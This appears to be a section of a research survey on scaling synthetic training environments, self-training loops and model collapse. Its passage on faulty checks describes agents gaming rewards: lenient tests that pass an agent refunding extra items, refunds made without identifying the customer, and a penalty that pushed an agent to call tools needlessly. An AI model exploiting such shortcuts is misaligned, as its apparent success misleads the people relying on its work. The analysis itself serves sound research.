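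The figure of 0.41 is for variants of a single world, because the mathematics and code experiments used only a server that runs Python programs. In some variants, variables survived from one step to the next, and in others the server cut off output after 200 characters. In other subjects, where He and colleagues could separate new worlds from new variants, the exponent was 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for variants, about the same as for tasks. Changing only the content, such as the starting data, gave an exponent of 0.07. They also compared two sets of 64 software environments: a model trained on 64 variants of one code repository solved 18.0% of problems in unfamiliar repositories, while one trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%.

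Counting the files a generator produces can greatly overstate their variety. Researchers started with 2,048 generated environments for mathematics and code, and had 256 left after merging those with the same tools, data structure, behaviour and tests.

He et al. explain the order of the ratios by how firmly something outside the model constrains each kind of data. An interpreter runs a coded environment at every step, so errors show up. A synthetic task only needs a checkable reward, and a synthetic trajectory, which is an attempt sampled from the model, can repeat the model's habits. As the synthetic share grew, synthetic trajectories drifted from real ones faster than synthetic tasks or environments did, which fits this explanation.

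The exact ratios are less reliable than their order. According to the paper, success with synthetic tasks falls back to the level of real data alone at a ratio of 4.0, but is already 5% below that level at 3.4. These figures are inconsistent if success falls steadily as the ratio rises. The paper also describes keeping the total amount of data fixed and counts a synthetic item as worth at most one real item. Under those conditions, a mixture could never beat real data alone, yet the reported curves rise above that level before they fall. If real data did shrink as the synthetic share grew, that loss would cause part of the eventual decline.

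The researchers tested the laws by using them to divide a training budget for a 14-billion-parameter model. The model scored 51.3%, compared with 42.9% when nearly the whole budget went on more attempts. Price can also change the best choice. They estimate that a synthetic environment costs $4.10 and a task $0.18, so tasks are the better buy where variants and tasks have similar exponents. The models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the experiments on new worlds covered at most 11 worlds. The researchers claim only to have found the order of the exponents, and warn that their values may change for frontier models.

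### A second scaling law, from supervised training

Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 apps with 10,472 tools and 458,752 tasks. Reinforcement learning on every mixture would have taken too much compute, so they had another model, GLM-5.2, attempt the tasks and fine-tuned 849 student models on its successful trajectories.

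Their law has four inputs: the number of apps A, the tasks per app T, the starting databases per task S and the amount of data in each database D. At the returns desk, a second starting database would give Dana a different order history but leave her request the same. More data would add other customers and orders that the agent has to search through. The predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

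P = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the other constants come from fitting the data. The first factor sets a ceiling that depends on variety and complexity. The second determines how close the model gets to that ceiling as tasks are added, so more tasks for the same apps can't raise the ceiling. On runs with up to 16 times the compute used to fit it, the law's average error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a law based only on the total number of tasks.

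The best number of apps depended on the number of tasks. With 64 to 512 tasks, spreading them over 8 apps worked best, and from about 4,096 tasks, 64 apps clearly did. The researchers also directly compared two training sets of 32,768 tasks. One used 32 apps, with many tasks per app and one database per task. The other used 64 apps, with fewer tasks per app, four databases per task and more data in each database. On the harder part of AppWorld, a test of everyday jobs across several apps, the more varied set raised the score from 38.4% to 45.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters, but only from 73.8% to 74.1% for one with 27 billion.

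In both scaling studies, training on varied worlds worked better than more practice in familiar ones when the budget was large. Their numbers aren't directly comparable because the studies used different training methods and definitions. Returns to more data eventually diminished in both. In the terms of the compounding table, adding worlds from the same builder brings smaller and smaller gains unless the builder also improves.

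### Faulty checks and tasks that agents can game

Model-written environments contain many bugs. When Wang and colleagues had two models inspect 100 of their environments, GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 83%. In their own inspection, the researchers traced 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. The two models estimated that bugs made 11% to 14% of tasks impossible. Impossible tasks can mislead training because the agent may do everything right and still earn no reward. During training, the three Qwen3 models left 24% to 28% of the tasks unsolved, which can include both broken tasks and tasks that were too hard.

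Szot and colleagues apply the fail-then-pass test from the returns desk example to every task. It catches many impossible tasks and some tests that pass too easily, but it can still accept a lenient test. For example, a test that checks only for a £40 refund on the kettle fails on the untouched database and passes after the reference solution, but it also passes an agent that refunds the lamp as well.

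To make the check more reliable, Wang and colleagues used both code, which compares the database before and after an attempt, and a model, which reads the record of the attempt. The model can also report that the environment failed rather than the agent. The 8-billion-parameter agent scored 65.9% on BFCL when trained with the combined check, 60.0% with code alone and 55.5% with a model alone. The researchers also had models judge the same 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1's verdicts flipped 9.2% of the time, and those of an open Qwen model flipped 23.7% of the time. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, because the verdicts of a judge that accepted the same false claim every time would never flip.

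Even an accurate check can reward a shortcut. If the database contains only Dana's order, an agent can refund it without finding out who the customer is. Adding other orders removes that shortcut, which may be one reason Szot and colleagues saw large gains from fuller databases at high task budgets. Lyu and colleagues instead list forbidden actions for each task, though such a list covers only the shortcuts its writer thought of.

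Rewards can also encourage habits that nobody intended. In Agent World Model, a badly formed tool call ends the attempt and loses the agent a full point. After training, the 8-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on the part of BFCL that tests resistance to hallucination, which includes knowing when not to call a tool. Wang and colleagues think this penalty taught the agent to call tools when it should have declined. The scores of the 4- and 14-billion-parameter agents barely changed, so the explanation is uncertain.

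### Simulated users and real ones

A simulated customer answers the question it is asked, using a prepared list of facts. Real customers may misremember an order number, answer a different question or change their minds. An agent that practises only with cooperative simulations could learn to ask good questions but not to notice when the answers are unreliable.

Lyu and colleagues showed that practice with simulated users helps agents on τ²-bench. The users in τ²-bench are also simulated, in this case by an open Kimi K2 model, so the result shows transfer from one simulation to another. The study did not compare simulated users with people, and how well the skill carries over to real customers is an open question. A direct test would give human volunteers the same hidden details as the simulated users and compare the agent's success rate with each group, especially after a volunteer makes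 a mistake.

Other pipelines leave users out. Szot and colleagues give the agent complete instructions and acknowledge the lack of a user as a limitation. Agent World Model doesn't train agents to converse either, which may help explain why it did worse than EnvScaler on τ²-bench.

### Transfer beyond the synthetic worlds

An agent can score well in its training environments by learning patterns specific to the model that built them. Researchers check for this by testing agents in environments not used in training, but how strict the test is depends on what they hold out. He and colleagues tested software agents on repositories that did not overlap with the training set, but they tested web agents on new tasks on the same five sites used in training. The software test is therefore stronger evidence that an agent's skills transfer to new environments.

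Transfer was weakest on the hardest tasks. Wang and colleagues grouped BFCL tasks by the number of tool calls needed. Their 8-billion-parameter agent gained 26.7 points on the simplest group, 15.3 on the middle group and 1.1 on the hardest. The agent may have learned to use unfamiliar tools correctly without getting much better at making long plans. After training, it still failed almost nine times out of ten on MCP-Universe.

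A large dataset doesn't guarantee transfer either. Szot and colleagues trained two students on Nvidia's Nemotron-Agentic dataset, which contains 335,000 trajectories with simulated tool responses. In five of eight comparisons, the students did worse than before training. Training on the Apple team's full dataset raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 26.4% to 77.0% on the harder AppWorld tasks. But on ASTRA-Bench, a test of personal-assistant work, the 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 80.2% to 82.3%. The larger model had less room to improve, and it may also have had less to learn from its builder and teacher.

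### The model that builds and the model that learns

In these three pipelines, a stronger model builds the training environments and a weaker one learns in them, so part of the gain resembles distillation. The weaker model can still surpass the stronger one through reinforcement learning, because it learns from the results of its own attempts. Lyu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 44.7% on the τ²-bench phone-company tasks, compared with 37.7% for the 235-billion-parameter model that had written its training tasks. The larger model still had a higher average across all seven sets of tasks, 49.7% compared with 46.3%.

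More capable models seem to build more reliable environments. When Wang and colleagues ran their pipeline with three different models, the environment code worked 99% of the time with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 87% with GPT-5 and 77% with an open Qwen3.5 model. The judge found bugs in every Qwen3.5 environment it inspected. The variety of the environments hardly changed between models, and the comparison did not measure how well agents learned in them. Simulating the tools and users demands less capability. When Lyu and colleagues replaced their 30-billion-parameter simulator with a 235-billion-parameter one, the agents they trained did not improve.

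For gains to compound through this route, an agent trained in one set of environments would have to build better ones for the next round of training. Agent World Model doesn't do this, because the model that builds the environments stays the same. Wang and colleagues leave for future work a version in which the trained agent helps create new environments.

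## Does a model that trains on its own successes keep improving?

Only results from several rounds in a row can show whether self-training compounds. The best-known success is the game-playing program AlphaZero. Language models that train on their own successes usually improve most in the first round or two and then level off, although a few systems from 2026 kept improving for five to ten rounds.

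### Why AlphaZero kept improving

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero nothing but the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go. For any position, its network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, a search plays out many continuations, with the network deciding which ones to explore, and returns a new set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules give the actual result, z. Training then minimises

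l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where a runs over the possible moves, θ stands for the parameters and c is a constant. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the third keeps the parameters small.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search finds that it wins and gives it 60%. Training moves the network's probability towards 60%. In later games the search starts from a better guess, so it spends less time on bad moves and can find still better ones for the next round of training.

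AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, or about 300,000 steps. After 700,000 steps, it played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. Training this quickly required 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games alone.

This was possible because the rules score every game without error and the search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The opponent is always exactly as strong as the player, so the games never become too easy or hopeless, and new positions never run out. Most language tasks have no rules that score every answer without error, and a fixed list of problems doesn't get harder as the model improves. Sampling many answers can replace search, but only if there is a way to identify the best one.

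### STaR and the problems a model never solves

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early loop of this kind for reasoning in language models:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for each training problem.
2. Keep the reasoning that led to the known right answer.
3. For each problem it got wrong, reveal the answer as a hint and let it try again. Keep the new reasoning if it reaches the answer, but remove the hint.
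4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then repeat the process with the new model as the generator.

Because each round starts again from the original model, a gain can only carry over through the training data.

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, started with less than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right. Without the hints, it learned in stages, and generally did poorly at sums of one length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. This is compounding on a small scale, because success at one length supplied what the model needed to learn the next. Some of the later gains may have come from longer training, since the number of training steps also rose every round.

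On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds without hints, and to 10.7% after ten more rounds with hints. By the end, the model had produced usable reasoning for only 28.7% of the training problems. Zelikman and colleagues explain that the loop stalls because a problem the model never solves provides no training data. Hints were meant to fix this, but on GSM8K they added usable reasoning for only 0.5% of the problems.

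Sampling more varied answers didn't help either. It produced more answers that were right despite wrong reasoning, and training on those made the model worse. The same risk exists in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets one question in five right. STaR still raised accuracy there from 36.6% to 72.5%.

### A partial test for compounding

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried a simpler loop, ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to every problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, or 64 programs for every problem in APPS, a programming set. Known answers or unit tests gave each attempt y at a problem x a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then increased

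J(θ) = E[r(x, y) log p(y | x; θ)]

which amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the successes, since failures count for nothing. The researchers kept at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and like STaR, they fine-tuned the original model each time.

On MATH, the largest model reached 41% in the second round and 41.9% in the third, for a total gain of 6.3 points. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered the score. But accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily for both. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would hurt APPS scores more because APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH.

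The researchers also had the original model write three times as many MATH solutions and trained on them in a single round. The resulting model scored 40.3%, which was 1.6 points lower than when the same amount of sampling was spread over three rounds with a better generator each time. That is some of the most direct evidence of compounding in this literature, but the effect is small and may be noise. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and in another comparison a model trained on 4,000 questions did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000.

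### Proof checkers and longer loops

STaR and ReST-EM need problems with known answers or tests. Formal mathematics needs neither, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language. A model can therefore try to prove statements without being given a proof, and train on any proof that passes. According to Zelikman and colleagues, an early loop of this kind required problems translated into Lean, many attempts at each, a second model to estimate which partial proofs looked promising, and a starting model that had already been trained on a large mathematics dataset.

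Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero. A network proposes proof steps, a search explores them, and Lean checks the result. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants and trained on its proofs of them until it could solve the original problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from 2025, also trains on its own proofs. In each round, it retries problems that earlier rounds failed to solve and adds any new proofs to its training data.

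A proof checker such as Lean keeps nearly all false successes out of the data, but it doesn't ensure that the model can solve the next problem. AlphaZero gets problems of suitable difficulty automatically because it plays an equally strong opponent. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended question. A medal is a final score, so it doesn't show how much each round of training added.

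### When the model grades itself

Most responses to chatbot requests can't be checked against a proof or known answer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write answers and grade them. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 instruction examples written by people and 1,630 grading examples that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each out of five. Training then made the model more likely to produce the highest-scoring answer and less likely to produce the lowest-scoring one.

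| Measure | After human examples | After one self-graded round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model became a better judge without any new grading examples. This could make gains compound, because better grades produce better training data. The win rate also rose almost equally in both rounds. But the second round used 6,942 pairs, compared with 3,964 in the first, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether an unchanged judge would have done just as well. GPT-4 picked the winners, and model judges tend to favour longer answers, though the researchers' own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts supported the improvement.

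The model didn't get better at mathematics, and its GSM8K score fell in each self-graded round. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows, and they expect the effect to level off in practice. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to extend the method to mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole.

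### Models that invent their own problems

A model eventually has little left to learn from a fixed set of problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, therefore had a single model both write and solve programming problems. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

In the role of proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For a program that doubles a number and adds three, the input 5 gives 13. In the role of solver, the model may have to predict the 13, find an input that produces it, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer in every case. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the solver's average success rate on the problem:

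reward = 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

If the solver succeeds in one attempt out of eight, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875. If the solver succeeds in seven, the reward is 0.125, and if it always fails or always succeeds, the reward is zero. The proposer therefore does best with problems at the edge of the solver's ability, much as AlphaZero always faces an opponent of equal strength.

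Training raised the average scores of three Qwen coding models on coding and mathematics tests. The gain was 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. On coding tests similar to the practice problems, the smallest model levelled off, while the larger two were still improving after 200 training steps.

Most of the gain came in mathematics, although the models practised only on code. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20.2% to 43.0% in mathematics but only from 60.0% to 63.6% in coding. Practice with code may teach general reasoning, or it may bring out mathematics the model had already learned. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, which favours the second explanation, since random rewards had also improved a Qwen mathematics model but not Llama. "Zero data" describes only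 this stage of training, as all the models had already learned from vast amounts of human text.

R-Zero, another 2025 system, generates mathematics questions whose answers no program can check. A challenger model writes the questions, a solver model attempts each one several times, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. The challenger gets a higher reward for questions on which the solver's answers disagree and a lower one for repetitive questions. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), which reviews this family of methods, describes fast early gains followed by instability and collapse within a few rounds, as the model writing the problems drifts towards trivial or unsolvable ones.

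Later systems try to prevent this drift. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human examples to R-Zero's loop and trains on problems of medium difficulty. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), SPICE takes both questions and answers from documents. That paper's own method records why the solver keeps failing and writes new questions about those weaknesses. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) keeps only problems that the solver gets right some of the time, removes duplicates, and fills a fifth of each training set with older problems.

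The results differ widely. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), agents that practised web-style search questions peaked within about 50 training steps. In the second round, the 3-billion-parameter agent improved by 2.2% and the 7-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 0.372 to 0.360. Further rounds added little or nothing. *MM-Zero* (2026) applied the idea to a model that also processes images. Its average accuracy rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds and to 56.6% after two more. If these accuracy figures all cover the same tests, the model gained about 1.1 points per round in the first three rounds and about 1.2 in the next two, with no sign of slowing.

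The longest run is in *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which trained a judge alongside the challenger and solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers rather than from its own scores, and the researchers assume which answer in each pair is better based on how the models produced them. For example, they assume that an answer the solver built by splitting a problem into parts is better than one it wrote in a single attempt. Performance was still improving after ten rounds, while the methods used for comparison got worse after two. J-Zero finished an average of 4.2 points ahead of those methods on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points ahead on other tasks.

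*G-Zero* (2026) also works without an outside verifier, by training the model to prefer answers it wrote with a hint over those it wrote without one. These systems all train on short problems. *LongZero* (2026) extends the approach to questions about long documents, where the model also has to write the document and keep it consistent with the question and answer.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

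In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write better material for its own fine-tuning. In the inner loop of their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and collapsed in 1951, one note might be that the bridge stood for 19 years. A copy of the model fine-tunes on the notes and answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop uses ReST-EM to make the model more likely to write the kind of notes that led to the best answers.

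Accuracy on questions from SQuAD, a reading test, was 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone and 47.0% after fine-tuning with SEAL's notes. The gain therefore combines the benefit of writing notes at all with that of learning to write better ones. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, led to a lower score than SEAL's, perhaps because SEAL had been trained to write notes that suited the model learning from them.

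In a second experiment, a Llama model with a billion parameters chose training settings and ways to transform the examples in ARC, a set of visual puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% without the outer loop. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so these rates represent 29 and 8 successes. The researchers had also selected puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

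SEAL's gains didn't accumulate well. As the model learned new passages, its accuracy on earlier ones fell, according to The Decoder's *Researchers say they may have found a ladder*. Testing each set of notes also took 30 to 45 seconds, because a new copy of the model had to be trained and evaluated. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that learning one passage doesn't make a model better at learning the next. Any compounding would have to come from the outer loop, where the model gets better at writing notes. People wrote the template for SEAL's notes, while in the later paper the model designs its own template.

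### Why the gains level off

| System | What checks the answers | Rounds | Total gain | Did gains shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues | Rules of the game | 700,000 continuous steps | From random play to unbeaten against Stockfish | Hard to tell, because frequent draws compress chess ratings |
| STaR on GSM8K, Zelikman and colleagues | Known answers | 46 | 3.1% to 10.7% | Yes |
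| ReST-EM on MATH, Singh and colleagues | Known answers | 3 | 6.3 points | Yes |
| ReST-EM on APPS, Singh and colleagues | Unit tests | At least 2 | 5.6 to 6.4 points, depending on the model | Yes, the score fell after round 1 |
| Self-rewarding, Yuan and colleagues | The model itself | 2 | 9.9% to 20.4% | Slightly |
| Absolute Zero, 14 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues | Python | Continuous | 13.2 points | Still improving after 200 steps |
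| *Dr. Zero*, 7 billion parameters | Answers written by the proposer | At least 2 | Large in round 1 | Yes, the score fell in round 2 |
| *MM-Zero*, 8 billion parameters | The model itself | 5 | 50.7% to 56.6% | No |
| RemoteZero | A model that improves with the solver | 6 | 8.1 points from round 1 to round 6 | Yes |
| J-Zero, Chu and colleagues | A judge trained alongside | At least 10 | 4.2 and 8.0 points above other methods | Still improving at round 10 |
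| SEAL on SQuAD, Zweiger and colleagues | Questions about the passage | Several | 33.5% to 47.0% | Unclear |

The gains can't be compared directly across rows, because the tests and starting scores differ. But the table does show that reliable checking isn't enough to keep a model improving. ReST-EM got worse at programming after one round, even though it used unit tests, which are much more objective than a model's opinion. J-Zero used a model as its judge and kept improving for ten rounds.

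Several of the plateaus occurred because the models had exhausted their training problems. ReST-EM kept improving on its training problems after its test scores had stalled, and it did worse when it had fewer problems to train on. *RemoteZero* (2026), a system that locates places in satellite images, provides a more direct test. With a fixed set of questions, its accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, by which point it had nearly levelled off. When the researchers instead doubled the accumulated training data at each step, accuracy kept rising, so the plateau was not a fixed limit of the model. But if each further gain takes twice as much data, the process has diminishing returns and isn't compounding. More questions aren't always enough either, since *Dr. Zero* stalled even though it could generate an unlimited number of them.

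Self-training can also make a model's attempts less varied, which gives a verifier fewer different ones to choose from. This explanation doesn't fit ReST-EM, whose trained model solved more problems than the original however many attempts the researchers allowed, unlike the models in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities. In systems like R-Zero, the harm more likely comes from a loss of variety in the problems themselves. Once a challenger finds one kind of question that earns a high reward, it can keep earning that reward by writing more of the same, so these systems penalise repetition.

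Grading errors are a particular danger when the most common answer counts as correct. Suppose a solver always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. If it is right 60% of the time, the majority of nine attempts is right about 73% of the time, but if it is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 27%. Voting therefore improves the labels on easier questions and makes them worse on harder ones. R-Zero rewards its challenger for questions that split the solver's attempts, where the vote is least reliable.

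Such errors don't have to build up. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model started with some labelled problems and then labelled others itself. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as the problems got harder. J-Zero's long run also suggests that a judge can stay useful if it learns from something other than its own verdicts, although the comparison with other methods doesn't isolate the judge's contribution.

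How much a model improves also depends on the base model. Zelikman and colleagues couldn't get STaR started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition. Larger models gained more from *Absolute Zero*, but in the second round of *Dr. Zero* it was the larger agent whose performance slipped. Starting scores are also a poor predictor of improvement. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models in *Absolute Zero* began within a tenth of a point of each other, at about 40%, but the larger one finished almost 3 points ahead.

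## When does training on model output make models worse?

When a model trains on a selection of its own successful outputs, its performance usually levels off. If the outputs are unselected and replace human data, each new model can be worse than the last. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* and divide it into two stages. In early collapse, models lose rare content. In late collapse, their output hardly resembles the original data and often varies far less.

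### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Suppose a program fits a bell curve to the measured heights of 100 people, using only the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). It then discards the measurements, draws 100 invented heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

The maximum-likelihood fit, the curve that makes the sample most probable, is on average slightly too narrow. It measures distances from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. With n samples, each fit keeps on average 1 − 1/n of the previous variance, so after t rounds

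E[σₜ²] = σ₀² × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

where σ₀² is the original variance and E means the average over many runs. With 100 samples and 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance remains. With 1,000 samples, about 90% remains, and with 10, almost none.

Correcting the variance estimate doesn't prevent collapse. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the average variance over many runs stays constant. Yet Shumailov and colleagues prove that with a fixed sample size, the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Both hold because the random errors multiply. If the variance rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next, only 75% of it remains. A few runs with a huge variance keep the average constant while the variance shrinks in nearly all the others.

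*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than averages across runs, because a developer can't afford to train many sequences of large models. In the uncorrected example with 100 samples and 100 rounds, the average variance across runs is 37% of the original, but the median is only about 13%.

### Why rare cases vanish first

Sampling also removes rare content from text. Suppose a model writes 1,000 recipes, and the next model learns exactly the proportions in that batch and writes 1,000 more. If the first model has probability q of writing a particular recipe each time, the batch will lack that recipe with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, and then no later model can write it.

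| Recipe's original share | Chance that it has vanished after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 98% |

If each round of training uses only the previous round's output, a single item eventually makes up the whole dataset. Shumailov and colleagues show that each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) likewise proves, for a simple statistical model of language, that training only on model output always ends in collapse.

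These examples assume a perfect learner, so the only errors come from sampling. Real models can also err because they are unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to describe two separate peaks, or because the training procedure introduces distortions. Shumailov and colleagues warn that losing rare events can be unfair, because those events often concern marginalised groups.

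### Nine generations of a small language model

To test this on text, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 tokens to follow each block. They trained the next generation on the resulting dataset, which was as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

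The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained only on model-written text, but only slightly when each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles. However, the models that received real articles also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real text may not explain the whole difference.

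The damage was easy to see in the models' text. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled account of church architecture. The ninth-generation model continued the same passage with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers tried penalising repetition in case it was the cause, but later models then did even worse.

Even so, the later generations stayed well below the starting perplexity of 115, so they had kept part of what the first model learned. Using beam search to generate the text also probably sped up the decline, because it looks for the most probable continuation and so drops unusual wording faster than random sampling does.

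### Replacing human data or adding to it

Developers have little reason to throw away their old data, and web crawls collect old pages along with new ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both replacing the original data and adding to it. They pretrained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on the TinyStories collection. Each model generated a set of stories as large as the original set, and they trained a new model either on that set alone or on all the stories so far.

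The models became steadily worse at predicting held-out stories when each new set of synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to the old. Adding stories also gives later models more text, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which shows that keeping the original data helps for reasons besides quantity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, TinyStories, so the data didn't have to come from people to have this effect.

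Accumulating data worked less well for images. Models trained on photographs of faces still got worse, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and details such as glasses disappeared from their output.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed a simple case, in which each model fits a linear relationship to noisy data. With replacement, every round adds a new random error of the same typical size, so after n rounds the expected squared error is n times that of the first model. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in round i. Its random error moves the estimate only 1/i as far and therefore adds only 1/i² as much squared error. After n rounds,

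error = error of the first model × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, no matter how many rounds follow. A halfway option is to discard the old data but make each synthetic batch larger, so that round i uses i times as much data as the first. Each round then adds 1/i to the sum, which grows slowly but without limit.

| Rounds | Error with replacement (first model = 1) | With replacement by ever larger batches | With accumulation |
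|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Accumulation limits the damage in this case but doesn't improve the model. After 100 rounds the dataset is 100 times its original size, yet the error is 63% higher. If all the data had been real, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its starting value.

Other mathematical work supports the basic result and shows when it can fail. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves for bell curves and linear models that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stays in use. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. The proof relies on standard statistical assumptions, and the paper constructs artificial cases where they don't hold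 and collapse comes arbitrarily fast.

Real models also learn from one another's output. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent such a system as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. They prove that errors stay under control if every model receives information, directly or through other models, from a reliable source such as natural data. If one model learns only from itself, its errors can spread to any model that trains on its output. Distillation can therefore work even when all the student's data is synthetic, as long as the teacher is stable.

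### Can 1% of synthetic data do harm?

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach the more worrying conclusion that adding training data can stop improving a model even when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic.

A simple average shows how this can happen. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100, human measurements scatter around it with a typical error of 10, and a model always reports 90. If 1% of the data comes from the model, the average approaches 99.9 instead of 100 as the developer collects more data. With 100 data points, the random error in the average is about 1, which is too large for anyone to notice a shift of 0.1. With 10,000, the random error is about the same size as the shift, and with a million it is about a tenth as large. A small share of synthetic data therefore matters most to developers with very large datasets.

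Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models can make the problem worse. Their theory suggests that beyond a certain size, bigger models may reduce the harm without removing it, though that size can be extremely high for very large datasets.

This result seems to contradict that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses if its error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues count it as collapsed if more data no longer helps. The accumulating linear model avoids collapse by the first definition but not by the second. *Position* (2025), a review of 28 papers on the subject, found at least eight definitions, some of which conflict. Whether a model counts as collapsed can therefore depend on the definition used. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*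 (2026) reports that researchers there believe a single data point from the outside world could prevent collapse. They define a collapsed model as one that produces inaccurate gibberish, so a model can avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained on human data.

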